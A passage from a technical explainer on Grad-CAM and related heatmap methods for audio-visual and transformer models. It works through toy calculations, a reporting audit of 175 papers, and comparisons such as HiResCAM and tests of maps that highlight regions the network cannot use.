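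A second feature map, for open mouths, might have a value of 3 on the left dog and 0 on the right one. If a bark gives this map a weight of 0.4 and the dog map keeps its weight of 0.5, the left dog's heat is 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.4 = 3.2, and the right dog's is still 2. After rescaling, these values become 1 and 0.625. The sound has helped to distinguish the left dog, but only by giving weight to a visible difference that the image branch had already recorded. If the right dog had barked while the left one yawned, the same weights would still give the left dog more heat.

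### When the score compares the sound with the whole picture

In another common design, the network averages the image features over all positions and takes the dot product of that average with the audio embedding. Write vᵢⱼ for the list of values that the feature maps hold at one position. The score is:

y = s · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ vᵢⱼ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ s · vᵢⱼ

The gradient with respect to channel k is sₖ/Z at every position, so the channel weight is also sₖ/Z. The raw Grad-CAM value at a position is (s · vᵢⱼ)/Z, the dot product of the audio embedding and the visual feature vector at that position, divided by the constant Z. The audio embedding replaces the class weights used in class activation mapping.

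In *Jointly Discovering Visual Objects and Spoken Words from Raw Sensory Input*, Harwath, Recasens and colleagues (2018) used the same expansion for photographs and spoken descriptions. They compared every region of the image with every moment of the recording and called the resulting block of similarities a matchmap. The average of the whole matchmap equals the dot product of the image average and the audio average. Averaging the matchmap over time alone gives one value per region, and Grad-CAM recovers the same values before the ReLU, apart from the constant.

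In the dog-and-piano picture, suppose the first entry of the audio embedding corresponds to the dog feature map and the second to the piano feature map. Each map has four positions. The dog's activation is 4 and the piano's is 2.

| Audio embedding | Score | Raw heat on dog | Raw heat on piano | Rescaled heat on dog | Rescaled heat on piano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
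| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.01, 0) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Changing the sound from the first embedding to the second moves the heat from the dog to the piano. The third embedding, which might come from a recording that the audio branch hardly recognises, gives a match a hundred times weaker than the first but the same finished map.

Many systems divide each embedding by its length before comparing them, which turns the dot product into a cosine similarity. *Discriminative Sounding Objects Localization via Self-supervised Audiovisual Matching* (2020) does this for the sound and image features "to eliminate the impact of scale". The embedding (0.01, 0) then becomes (1, 0), so even the score no longer shows that the response was faint. When each image region is normalised, a patch of lawn with the features (0.1, 0) and the dog with the features (4, 0) match the sound (1, 0)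 equally well, so a similarity map can colour both equally.

If the network normalises only the averaged image features, Grad-CAM no longer reproduces each region's similarity to the sound. Multiplying all the image features by the same number leaves the cosine unchanged, so the raw heat over the whole picture always adds up to zero. With both objects present and the sound (1, 0), the dog's cell is positive and the piano's cell is negative by the same amount. With the dog alone, the match is perfect and the cosine is already 1, so no small change can raise it. The gradient is therefore zero and the map is blank.

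Grad-CAM can also highlight regions that don't affect the score when the score uses the best-matching region instead of the average. Harwath and colleagues tried several ways of turning the matchmap into a score, and retrieval worked best when the score counted only the most similar region for each moment of speech. The gradient is then zero everywhere except at those regions. But Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all positions, so it produces the same channel weights as for the ordinary average, given the same features. Suppose two dogs match a sound with strengths of 4 and 3. Only the first affects the score, so removing the second from the picture would change nothing, but the second still gets three quarters as much heat as the first.

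The derivation shows what the map computes but does not guarantee that the map is highest at the sound source. Training on an average only weakly constrains individual regions. *Localizing Visual Sounds the Easy Way* (2022) tried training with the average of the image features over all positions and with their maximum, and neither version located sounding objects accurately. The paper argues that requiring a match everywhere is a poor objective because most of an image makes no sound. Its own method did much better but assumes that at least one sounding object is visible, so the result may not hold for videos with an off-screen source.

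RCGrad is close to the averaged design, but its target layer is earlier in the image network. The later layers and the shortcut come between that layer and the comparison with the sound, so heat only approximately equals similarity there. The sound can change the weights of RCGrad's feature maps but not the maps themselves, so RCGrad has the same difficulty with two identical dogs.

### When the sound enters the image branch

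The feature maps can change with the sound only if the network combines sound and picture before the layer that produces them. Owens and Efros built their network this way. It processes the video and the waveform separately for a few layers, then copies the audio values for each moment to every position in the frame and stacks them with the video's feature maps. The result passes through more convolutional layers, whose features can respond to a combination of picture and sound at one place.

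Suppose the left dog opens its mouth in frames 1 and 3, the right dog opens its mouth in frames 2 and 4, and barks occur in frames 1 and 3. A feature that counts the moments when movement and sound coincide is 2 on the left dog and 0 on the right. Delaying the barks by one frame reverses the values. Here the audio changes the feature maps as well as their weights.

Early fusion lets a network use timing, but this helps only when something visible happens in time with the sound. A model that takes a single photograph has no such movement to use. Even with video, the network copies the same audio values to every position, so two patches that look and move alike, with similar surroundings, get the same features, except near the edge of the frame.

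Owens and Efros took their class activation maps from the last convolutional layer and coloured each position by the absolute value of its contribution to the synchrony score. A patch with a contribution of −3, which suggests that sound and picture are out of sync, is therefore as hot as one with +3. Grad-CAM's ReLU would keep only the positive contribution. Ignoring the sign is suitable for finding patches that carry information about timing, but a hot patch in their figures is not necessarily evidence that the sound belongs to it.

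In a video layer before the fusion, the feature maps for a given video are the same whatever the soundtrack, and only their Grad-CAM weights can change. A paper that applies Grad-CAM to a model with early fusion therefore needs to state whether the target layer comes before or after the fusion. Transformers mix the inputs differently, and work on them, such as *Attribution-Guided Shared-Private Decoupling for Noise-Reduced Audio-Visual Representation Learning* (2026), combines gradients with attention weights instead of feature maps.

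### Grad-CAM as a training tool

Qian and colleagues used Grad-CAM during training rather than to visualise a finished model. Their network scores each class separately for the image and the sound. For each class, they compute one Grad-CAM map on the image branch and another on the audio branch. They use each map to weight an average of that branch's features, which gives one image embedding and one audio embedding per class. If a video contains speech and gunfire, the method can separate the two and train the network to bring the audio embedding of the gunfire close to the image embedding of the gun.

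The finished system produces its heatmap by measuring the distance between the audio embedding for a class and the image features at every position, then colouring the closest positions most strongly. Someone who knows only that the method uses Grad-CAM could easily mistake these heatmaps for Grad-CAM maps.

The researchers also tried class activation maps on their own. They had the audio branch estimate which classes were present, then added up the image maps for those classes, weighted by the estimates. The sound could therefore influence which classes were highlighted, as it can in the simple additive classifier. On a set of annotated photographs, this located the source well enough in 44.2% of cases, compared with 52.2% for the full method. The class maps could not distinguish a violin from a piano because there were only seven broad classes and both instruments counted as "music". Finer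 labels would fix this, but they still would not distinguish one violin from another.

### Heatmaps over a spectrogram

The same calculation works on the audio branch, where the feature maps form a grid over the spectrogram. A hot patch marks the time and pitch of features that raised the score, such as a short burst when a dog barks. Heat at the left edge usually means that something happened early in the clip, not on the left side of the scene. If the classifier adds an image term to a sound term, the spectrogram map of a class score is the same for every picture, just as the image map is the same for every sound.

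These maps are also coarse. Qian and colleagues applied one directly as a mask to extract a single instrument from a mixture, and the signal-to-distortion ratio (a measure of separation quality, where higher is better) was −2.78 dB. It was 6.53 dB when they used the located visual object to guide a separation network. They attribute the mask's poor result to the map's low resolution, though the comparison is not quite even because only the second approach used a network trained for separation.

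In *Towards Localisation of Keywords in Speech Using Weak Supervision*, Olaleye, van Niekerk and Kamper (2020) measured how well Grad-CAM finds when a word is spoken. They trained networks to detect which of 1,000 words occur in a spoken sentence, using training data that did not include the words' timing. They checked whether the heatmap's peak for a word fell within the time it was spoken. Grad-CAM was right for 17.8% of the words, while a network built to score each word at each moment was right for 63.6%.

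The network behind the Grad-CAM maps scored slightly higher on word detection than the other network, with an F1 score, which combines missed words and false alarms, of 63.2 against 61.4. Weaker word recognition therefore cannot explain its poor timing. The maps did show peaks on many words besides the target, and Olaleye and colleagues suspect that Grad-CAM works better for classifiers that choose a single label than for those that can report many words at once.

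Averaging the gradients may also cause the problem. The network keeps only the largest value of each feature over time, so only that moment receives a gradient. Grad-CAM applies the resulting weight to the whole sentence, so any other word that activates the same feature is also highlighted. A score that uses only the best-matching image region loses position in the same way.

In a more recent test, *Evaluating the Temporal Detection Capability of Integrated Gradients Applied on Sound Classifier*, Dumpis and Virtanen (2026) got better results with integrated gradients, a different method that adds up gradients along a path from silence to the recording. They applied it to a household-sound classifier that had learned only which sounds occur in a clip. They measured timing by intersection over union (IoU), the time shared by the marked and true intervals divided by the total time that either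 covers. The mean IoU was 0.39, compared with 0.19 for random values and 0.16 for marking the loud parts. Two networks with timing built in reached 0.42 and 0.45.

The gap to those two networks may be larger than in these figures. In a separate comparison of thresholds for marking moments, the two networks' best IoUs were 0.54 and 0.65, while integrated gradients still peaked at 0.39. With the common choice of marking only the top fifth of moments, integrated gradients fell to 0.34. The type of sound mattered even more, with an IoU of 0.67 for an electric shaver or toothbrush and 0.20 for dishes. The test also left out every sound the classifier missed.

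Dumpis and Virtanen did not measure Grad-CAM and name it only as a comparison for future work, so their 0.39 is not evidence that a Grad-CAM map over a spectrogram has similar timing. Integrated gradients assigns a value to each sample of the waveform, whereas Grad-CAM averages its gradients over a coarse grid. The keyword experiment gives some reason to expect Grad-CAM to do worse.

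## Extra choices when the model is a transformer

Many recent audio-visual models are transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps. Researchers who apply Grad-CAM to these models must first choose which of the network's internal values to use in place of the feature maps. Different choices can produce very different heatmaps of the same photograph.

### Inside a vision transformer

ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, cuts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It turns each patch into a token, a list of 768 numbers that encodes the patch's content and position. The model then adds a CLS (classification) token, which corresponds to no patch and is used to summarise the picture. All 197 tokens pass through 12 blocks, and the classifier computes its scores from the CLS token alone.

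Each block begins with self-attention, for which it computes three shorter lists from every token: a query, a key and a value. The attention weight from token i to token j depends on how well i's query matches j's key:

Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( qᵢ · kⱼ / √d )

Here d is the length of a query, and the softmax makes each token's weights add up to 1. The output for token i is the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ. Each block of ViT-B/16 has 12 attention heads, which do this in parallel with different learned weights. The block adds their combined output to the original tokens, then passes each token separately through a small fully connected network, the MLP, and adds that result too.

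Cross-attention uses the same formula but takes the queries from one input and the keys and values from another. If the queries come from the sound and the keys and values come from the image, each sound token collects information from the image patches.

Wall and colleagues list six tensors (arrays of numbers) in each block that could replace the feature maps. The sizes below are for ViT-B/16.

| Tensor | Size | What it holds |
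|---|---|---|
| Normalised tokens entering attention | 197 × 768 | Each token before this block mixes it with others |
| Attention weights | 12 × 197 × 197 | How much each token takes from every other, per head |
| Head outputs | 12 × 197 × 64 | Each token's weighted average of values, per head |
| Normalised tokens entering the MLP | 197 × 768 | Tokens after mixing |
| MLP output | 197 × 768 | What the MLP adds to each token |
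| Block output | 197 × 768 | Tokens passed to the next block |

The 768-number tokens are the most similar to convolutional features, because the 196 patch tokens form a 14 by 14 grid and each of the 768 entries can serve as a channel. But self-attention can carry information across the whole picture from the first block, so by the later blocks the token for a patch of lawn may contain a good deal of information about a dog elsewhere in the picture. Attention weights differ even more from feature maps, because each weight describes a pair of tokens and a heatmap needs one value per patch. Researchers usually take the row of weights from the CLS token to the patches and treat the heads as channels.

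### Choices that change the map

The choice of layers matters a great deal. In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, Su and Luo (2026) combine attention, values and gradients, and sum the results over several blocks of ViT-B/16. On VOC 2012, a collection of annotated photographs, the intersection over union between the heatmap and the labelled objects was 0.37 with the last eight blocks, 0.28 with all twelve, 0.21 with the last four and 0.15 with only the last. Changing how strongly they smoothed the attention weights had a similar effect, with overlaps of 0.11, 0.37 and 0.21 at three settings.

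When Su and Luo removed patches in order of their heat and recorded the effect on the prediction, using all twelve blocks did slightly better than using eight, even though the settings with the best overlap used eight. A researcher who chooses the layer by how neatly the heat covers the object may therefore get a map that reflects the model less well.

The researcher also has to choose whose gradients to use. For a tensor with one row per token, write zᵢₖ for entry k of token i. The nearest equivalent of ordinary Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the patches:

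αₖ = (1/196) Σᵢ ∂y/∂zᵢₖ

Another option is to take the gradient at the CLS token only, αₖ = ∂y/∂z_CLS,ₖ. Either way, the heat on patch i is ReLU(Σₖ αₖzᵢₖ). Wall and colleagues also describe a lung nodule classifier whose designers averaged the gradients over the entries of each token, which gives one weight per patch instead of one per channel. They called this Grad-CAM as well.

The analyst must also choose whether to add the attention heads' contributions before or after applying the ReLU. If one head contributes 3 to a patch and another contributes −2, adding them first gives 1, but applying the ReLU to each head first gives 3.

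Finally, to map the values back onto the image, the usual procedure drops the CLS token and arranges the other 196 values row by row in a grid. Any other tokens that don't correspond to an image patch, such as the distillation token in DeiT, must also be dropped.

### Why maps from the last layer can be blank

In a standard vision transformer, averaging the gradients over the patches fails at the output of the last block. The classifier reads only the CLS token there, so changing a patch token has no effect on the score:

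∂y/∂zᵢₖ = 0 for every patch i

All the channel weights are then zero, and so is the map. The same happens with the tokens entering the last MLP and with the MLP's output, because patch tokens can no longer affect the CLS token after the last attention step. The tokens entering that attention step can still affect it, so they receive gradients. The popular library *pytorch-grad-cam* computes its transformer maps from the tokens entering a block's attention step.

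Using the CLS token's gradient fills in the blank map, but the resulting heat is not evidence that the prediction depends on the highlighted patch tokens. Replacing all 196 patch tokens with zeros at the output of the last block would leave the score unchanged. The heat shows which patch tokens contain features that would raise the score if they were in the CLS token, which may well help to find the dog.

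A model that averages its patch tokens before classifying does not have this problem, because every patch receives a gradient. Wall and colleagues cite a comparison on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In that comparison, averaging the patch tokens gave maps that covered objects more completely than those from the CLS token, though the CLS maps were sharper.

### What survives cross-attention

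If a model represents a recording as 208 tokens and a photograph as 196, one per image patch, and the sound tokens supply the queries, each attention head has a 208-by-196 table of weights. Any row has one weight per patch and can be overlaid on the photograph as a heatmap. The attention output also has 208 rows, one per sound token. It contains information from the photograph, but its entries no longer correspond to patches, so it cannot be reshaped into an image map.

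In this arrangement, therefore, only two of the six tensors keep the image layout: the normalised image tokens that enter cross-attention and the attention weights. Unless the model has mixed the inputs earlier, the sound can change the image tokens' Grad-CAM weights but not the tokens themselves, as in a convolutional layer before fusion. The attention weights depend on both inputs.

If the image patches supply the queries instead, the output has one row per patch and keeps the image layout. Each patch's attention weights are then spread over the sound tokens. A paper that takes a map from cross-attention needs to state which input supplied the queries and which supplied the keys and values.

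A report of a transformer heatmap also needs to state which attention rows it used, since every query token has its own map. Wall and colleagues drew separate maps for the words in "A dog on a white bed" with BLIP, a model of images and text. The maps differed between words and between layers. In later layers, the heat spread out or vanished for most words because the score depended less and less on any text token other than CLS. ALBEF, another image-text model, averages the maps over all words and heads. In a recording of a dog barking, the same averaging would merge the maps for the bark with those for the silence around it.

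### An audit of 175 papers

In August 2026, Wall and colleagues published the audit mentioned earlier, which checked how papers describe these choices. They searched Google Scholar on 17 April 2026 for papers since 2021 that mention both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept those from the CVF repository of computer vision conferences, the proceedings of the NeurIPS machine learning conference, or the journal *IEEE Access*, which left about 550. They screened these by hand for papers that had applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a transformer, and added earlier works that those papers relied on for their method. The final set of 175 included papers on models that combine convolution with attention, but not papers that used only the original class activation mapping.

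| What the paper cited for its Grad-CAM method | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only methods made for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| A transformer version it used, or its own justification | 26 | 15% |
| A transformer version, without stating that it used it | 18 | 10% |
| Only the *pytorch-grad-cam* code | 17 | 10% |
| Nothing | 13 | 7% |

Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 defined their own method and 13 adopted one of those methods, most often ALBEF's. The 175 papers include MA-AVT, a 2024 audio-visual transformer, and the audit lists no transformer version of Grad-CAM among that paper's citations. The maps served only as illustrations in 135 papers, as a working part of a system in 23, and for measurements in 17.

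Wall and colleagues also used ViT-B/16 to make maps of one photograph of a terrier, which the model had classified correctly. They varied the block, the tensor and the source of the gradients, and included raw attention for comparison. Twelve blocks, six tensors and two kinds of gradient already give 144 combinations, and Wall and colleagues put the number of plausible maps at well over 100. Some maps marked the dog, some marked its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the dog. Maps from the middle blocks often looked more convincing than those from the last.

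The number of combinations does not measure how much maps usually disagree, since many combinations may give similar maps and the illustration used a single image. The audit measured how well papers describe their method, not whether their maps are faithful to the model. Some researchers may have made sensible choices in their code but not reported them. Even so, the sample is large and comes mostly from leading venues, so the poor reporting is probably typical.

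If a paper on a transformer says only "we used Grad-CAM", readers cannot reproduce the heatmap or interpret it. They also cannot tell whether the researchers fixed the procedure in advance or tried twenty and chose the one that highlighted the dog. If they chose it that way, the position of the heat is weak evidence even for claim 1, that features favouring the class are active there.

Researchers can describe these choices adequately in a sentence or two. For example, they might write that they differentiated the "dog barking" score with respect to the normalised tokens entering block 12, averaged the gradients over the 196 patches, dropped the CLS token and arranged the remaining tokens in a 14 by 14 grid. If the map is based on attention weights, they should also say which rows of the attention matrix they used and how they combined the heads.

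### Weighting attention by its gradient

In 2021, Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf proposed an explanation method built for transformers. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the score with respect to that weight, removes the negative products and averages over the heads. *Attribution-Guided Shared-Private Decoupling for Noise-Reduced Audio-Visual Representation Learning*, published in November 2026, writes the rule for one block as:

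C = I + meanₕ( (∇Aₕ ⊙ Aₕ)⁺ )

Aₕ is the table of attention weights for head h, ∇Aₕ holds the gradients, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and ⁺ sets negative numbers to zero. The identity matrix I represents the shortcut by which each token also passes through the block unchanged. Multiplying these tables across all the blocks traces the score back to the patches, and the CLS row of the product is the heatmap. (In their first version, Chefer and colleagues used relevance scores from an older technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, in place of Aₕ.)

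To see how this differs from raw attention, suppose that in the last block the CLS token puts most of its weight on a patch of sky, and the score under study is "dog":

| | Sky | Dog | Piano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gradient of the score | 0 | 5 | −3 |
| Product | 0 | 1 | −0.6 |
| After removing negatives | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A raw attention map would be hottest on the sky, even though the information the CLS token received from the sky did not affect the score. The gradient-weighted map highlights only the dog.

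The main difference from Grad-CAM is that each attention weight keeps its own gradient instead of sharing an average over positions. In the last block, the gradient for patch j is g · vⱼ, where vⱼ is the patch's value and g is the gradient of the score with respect to the head's output for the CLS token. Multiplying this by the attention weight Aⱼ gives Aⱼ(g · vⱼ), which estimates how much patch j contributed to the score through that head. Su and Luo's method uses nearly the same product but keeps the negative values, so the piano would show up as evidence against "dog".

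The estimate treats each attention weight as if it could change independently, but the network computes the weights from the image and they must sum to 1. A patch that matters because it draws attention away from another patch may therefore get no heat.

These maps can also be very compact. In Su and Luo's test on ImageNet, an average of 91% of the area that a relevance-propagation method marked was on the labelled object, but the marked area covered only 22% of the object. For attention rollout, which multiplies raw attention weights across blocks, the figures were 73% and 47%.

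Chefer and colleagues used the CLS token's attention in the last layer as the feature map for their Grad-CAM baseline. They described this as the best way they had found, but did not derive it. Three other papers in the audit adopted it. A claim that a method outperforms "Grad-CAM" on transformers may therefore apply only to this version.

### Two audio-visual transformers with different results

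In PE-AV, the large retrieval model that Malard and colleagues examined, neither gradients nor attention located the source of the sound. Its developers trained it on roughly 100 million audio-video pairs. A 24-layer frame encoder condenses each frame into one token, and a video encoder then combines the tokens from 16 frames.

Malard and colleagues computed the gradient of the match between sound and video with respect to each visual token, and used the gradient's length as that token's heatmap value. They tested this method on AVATAR, a set of 5,000 videos with outlines of the sounding objects, where its average overlap score was 4.14 out of 100. Their own system, which adds trained layers to PE-AV, scored 26.22. They did not score PE-AV's own attention maps, so their finding about those maps is based on one illustrated video.

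They got that score by attaching the added layers to layer 16 of the frame encoder, the best of the five they tried. Attaching them to the last layer still gave a score of 15.92.

The November 2026 work had much better results with Layer-Truncated Attribution (LTA), which applies the rule of Chefer and colleagues only to the last block. The model compares a CLS token for the frame with a CLS token for four seconds of sound. LTA differentiates their dot product with respect to the attention weights from the CLS token to the patches. This adds about 6.5% to the computation of a forward pass. In the published examples, the heatmaps highlight a musical instrument and the face of a crying baby.

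The researchers measured the maps on AVSBench, a set of videos with hand-drawn masks of the sounding objects. They then replaced each soundtrack with one from another clip and scored the new map against the mask of the original source. The table gives the mean intersection over union in percent.

| Heatmap | Original sound | Wrong sound |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of each patch to the sound | 22.3 | 22.2 |
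| Raw attention | 34.2 | 34.4 |
| LTA | 44.2 | 34.7 |

The full method of Chefer and colleagues, which traces relevance through all the blocks, scored 44.5 with the original sound, so the earlier blocks added almost nothing. Su and Luo, by contrast, found that the last block alone was the worst choice, so advice about layers for one model may not apply to another.

The wrong sound lowered LTA's score by 9.5 points, which is good evidence that the recording affects the map. But LTA kept nearly four fifths of its score and did about as well as raw attention. Much of its success on these videos therefore seems to come from finding prominent objects, which doesn't require sound.

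In another test, the researchers kept only the half of the tokens with the most LTA heat and used the model to find the matching recording for each video. The model ranked the right recording first in 44.1% of cases, compared with 31.7% with all the tokens and 8.9% with the half that had the least heat. The gap between the two halves suggests that the match depends on the hot tokens. The gain over the full set is less impressive than it looks, because LTA used the correct recording to choose which tokens to keep.

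The different benchmarks explain part of the contrast with PE-AV. Malard and colleagues' own system scored 26.22 on AVATAR but 39.31 on the single-source part of AVSBench, so AVATAR is probably harder. That difference is far too small to explain a score of 4.14.

The calculations differ more. A heatmap based on the length of the gradient, which is never negative, gives a patch that lowers the match as much heat as one that raises it. It also ignores how much information the patch passed on. LTA uses both the gradient's sign and the attention weight. Its gradient also has a short path, because the CLS token in the last block collects information directly from the patches and then enters the comparison. In PE-AV, the gradient passes back through the video encoder and the step that condenses each frame.

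Training may matter as well. The model behind LTA also learned to reconstruct hidden patches of the picture and the spectrogram, which favours keeping local detail in its patch tokens, whereas PE-AV learned to match whole clips. Applying LTA to PE-AV would help separate the model's effect from the method's, but neither team ran that experiment.

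## Checking for highlighted regions the model did not use

Grad-CAM gives each feature map one weight for the whole image, even though later layers may use different parts of that map differently. The heatmap can therefore highlight a region that had no effect on the score or even lowered it.

### How averaging the gradients misplaces heat

Suppose a network has a single 2×2 feature map that responds to dogs and a final linear layer with a separate weight for each position. A photograph shows two similar dogs, one at the top left and one at the bottom right. If the barking dogs in the training clips were usually at the top left, the layer may have learned a large weight there and zero elsewhere.

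| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Position weight | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contribution to the score | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raw Grad-CAM heat | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Rescaled heat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The score is 3 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 6, and all of it comes from the dog at the top left. The gradient at each position equals that position's weight, so Grad-CAM averages 2, 0, 0 and 0 to get a channel weight of 0.5. It then multiplies the whole feature map by 0.5, which gives both dogs the same heatmap value. Yet changing the bottom-right dog's feature value from 3 to 0 would leave the score at 6.

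If the last weight is −1 instead of 0, the bottom-right dog lowers the score by 3, to 3. The channel weight falls to 0.25 and the raw heat on each dog to 0.75, but rescaling brings both dogs back to 1. The ReLU keeps the bottom-right dog because its heat is still positive. If the last weight is −2, the gradients average to zero and the map is blank, even though one dog adds 6 to the score and the other subtracts 6.

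Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced this fault to the averaging step and proposed leaving it out. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each value in a feature map by its own gradient and then adds up the feature maps:

Hᶜᵢⱼ = Σₖ (∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ) · Aᵏᵢⱼ

In the first example, HiResCAM gives 6 to the top-left cell and 0 to the others. When the last weight is −1, it gives 6 to the top-left cell and −3 to the bottom-right cell, and the ReLU then sets the −3 to zero. In both cases, the values before the ReLU add up to the score.

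The averaging can also hide a real response to sound. Suppose a video model compares the timing of the barks with each dog's movements and uses the result to set the position weights. The weight is 2 at the position of the barking dog, which is top left in one recording and bottom right in the other, and 0 elsewhere. If we hold the position weights fixed while computing the gradients, Grad-CAM produces the same map for both recordings, with both dogs highlighted. HiResCAM highlights only the dog that barked.

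### The proof for networks with one fully connected layer

Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM divides the score exactly among the cells for networks with a single fully connected layer after the last convolutional layer. The proof requires that the map be taken from that convolutional layer and computed for the raw score rather than a probability.

Such a network puts all the values of the last feature maps into one long list, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds a constant b:

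yᶜ = Σᵢⱼ Σₖ wᵏᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ + b

Raising Aᵏᵢⱼ by a small amount raises the score by wᵏᵢⱼ times that amount, so the gradient is wᵏᵢⱼ. Putting this into the HiResCAM formula gives:

Hᶜᵢⱼ = Σₖ wᵏᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ

Each cell is the inner sum in the formula for the score, so it shows how much its position added to or subtracted from the score. The cells plus b add up to yᶜ. Grad-CAM replaces every wᵏᵢⱼ with its average over all positions, so its cells generally do not match these contributions.

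An audio-visual classifier could concatenate the full grid of image features with an audio embedding and apply one linear layer. The proof would then cover only the image term, so the heatmap's cells would add up to the image's contribution to the score.

Draelos and Carin offer no guarantee for HiResCAM in networks with several fully connected layers. *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020) shows that in networks built with ReLUs, gradient times activation adds up to the score once a bias term is included, but the value for an individual cell can still misstate that cell's effect on the score. Suppose the score is the larger of two cells' values, 4 and 3. HiResCAM gives 4 to the first cell and 0 to the second. Removing the first cell lowers the score by only 1, because the second value then becomes the score.

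The guarantee also applies to cells in the grid, not to the patches of the photograph beneath them. *FAME* (2026) found that deeper networks have much larger receptive fields than methods of this family assume, so a cell's value can depend on parts of the photograph outside its patch.

### How much the maps differ in practice

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. They used versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer without average pooling, and measured the distance between each method's maps and the exact contributions. With the ResNet version, Grad-CAM's mean distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class, which follows from the proof.

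People often preferred Grad-CAM's maps to HiResCAM's, although Grad-CAM's were less accurate about which regions the model used. Online workers compared 250 pairs of maps without knowing which method had produced each one. For most classes, they more often judged Grad-CAM's highlighted area to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, workers chose Grad-CAM's map as more focused in 53% of answers and HiResCAM's in 26%. Grad-CAM also matched object outlines slightly better with the ResNet version, where its mean intersection over union was 31.8%, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM.

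The difference can also change what a map seems to show about a model. In two chest scans where the network had predicted lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

### When averaging does no harm

Many audio-visual classifiers average the image features over all positions before fusion. The score then depends only on the average of each feature map, so the gradient is the same in every cell, as in the networks built for CAM. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore produce the same map, regardless of how many layers follow the pooling or how those layers use the sound. A standard ResNet ends with average pooling, so averaging the gradients does not make Grad-CAM highlight unused regions in last-layer maps from the simple two-branch classifiers that Peng and colleagues describe.

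The agreement applies only to the layer just before the pooling. In earlier layers, the gradients can vary from one position to another. RCGrad takes its map from inside the last block of its ResNet, so the map may still highlight regions the model did not use. This may also happen with models that score only the best-matching region or use attention to weight the regions.

Even where averaging the gradients does no harm, a gradient may not reflect how much a region contributes. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) tested image-search models that average their features and compare them by cosine similarity. The researchers blurred the 30% of pixels that each map ranked highest and measured the effect on the match. With DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM scored 0.12 and a version of CAM that uses integrated gradients scored 0.20 (higher is better). Averaging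 the gradients probably did not contribute to this gap, because the models average their features. The more likely cause is that cosine similarity is not linear. Many audio-visual models use the same kind of match score. The integrated-gradients version needs roughly a hundred runs of the network for each map.

### Other ways to set the channel weight

Four common variants of Grad-CAM still give each feature map a single weight:

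- Grad-CAM++ averages only the positive gradients, and uses higher derivatives of the score to decide how much each position counts.
- XGrad-CAM, the method proposed in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, averages the gradients but counts positions with high activations more.
- Score-CAM uses each feature map as a mask over the image and bases its weight on the class score of the masked image.
- Ablation-CAM sets each feature map to zero in turn and uses the fraction of the score that is lost.

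*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gave a reason to abandon gradients. Wang and colleagues took three feature maps from one image and gave the network as input only the region that each map highlighted. The map with the largest Grad-CAM weight raised the class score the least. *Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) also avoids gradients, in response to criticism of gradient-based methods.

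A better channel weight does not correct the error in the two-dog example. Both dogs have an activation of 3, so any single weight gives them equal heat. XGrad-CAM sets the weight at 1, which gives each dog a heat of 3. The total of 6 equals the score, but half of it is on the dog that contributed nothing to the score.

### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested these methods on a trained network whose output cannot depend on part of the image. They removed the last pooling step from VGG-16, leaving a 14 by 14 grid before the first fully connected layer. They fixed that layer's weights at zero for the bottom nine rows of the grid and trained the network on ImageNet.

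The top five rows still depend on pixels below them because each cell has a wide receptive field. Tracing the connections back to the photograph shows that the bottom 54 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the score. The network still performed well. The correct label was among its five highest-ranked labels for 87.0% of test images and was its first choice for 66.5%, compared with 90.4% and 71.5% for the same network without the restriction.

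The researchers then made two sets of images, each with one image for each of 100 kinds of animal. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top of one photograph to a strip from another photograph of the same kind of animal. For STACK-GEN, they used an image generator to draw one animal stacked on another of the same kind, then cropped the picture so that the lower animal was mostly in the unused strip. Repeating the animal makes the test demanding because feature maps that respond to the upper animal are likely to respond to the lower one too.

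For each heatmap, they divided the norm (the square root of the sum of the squared values) of the strip by the norm of the whole map. The table shows the average ratio, multiplied by 100.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
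| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Opti-CAM searches for the channel weights that give the masked image the highest score. EigenCAM highlights the dominant pattern in the feature maps without using the class.

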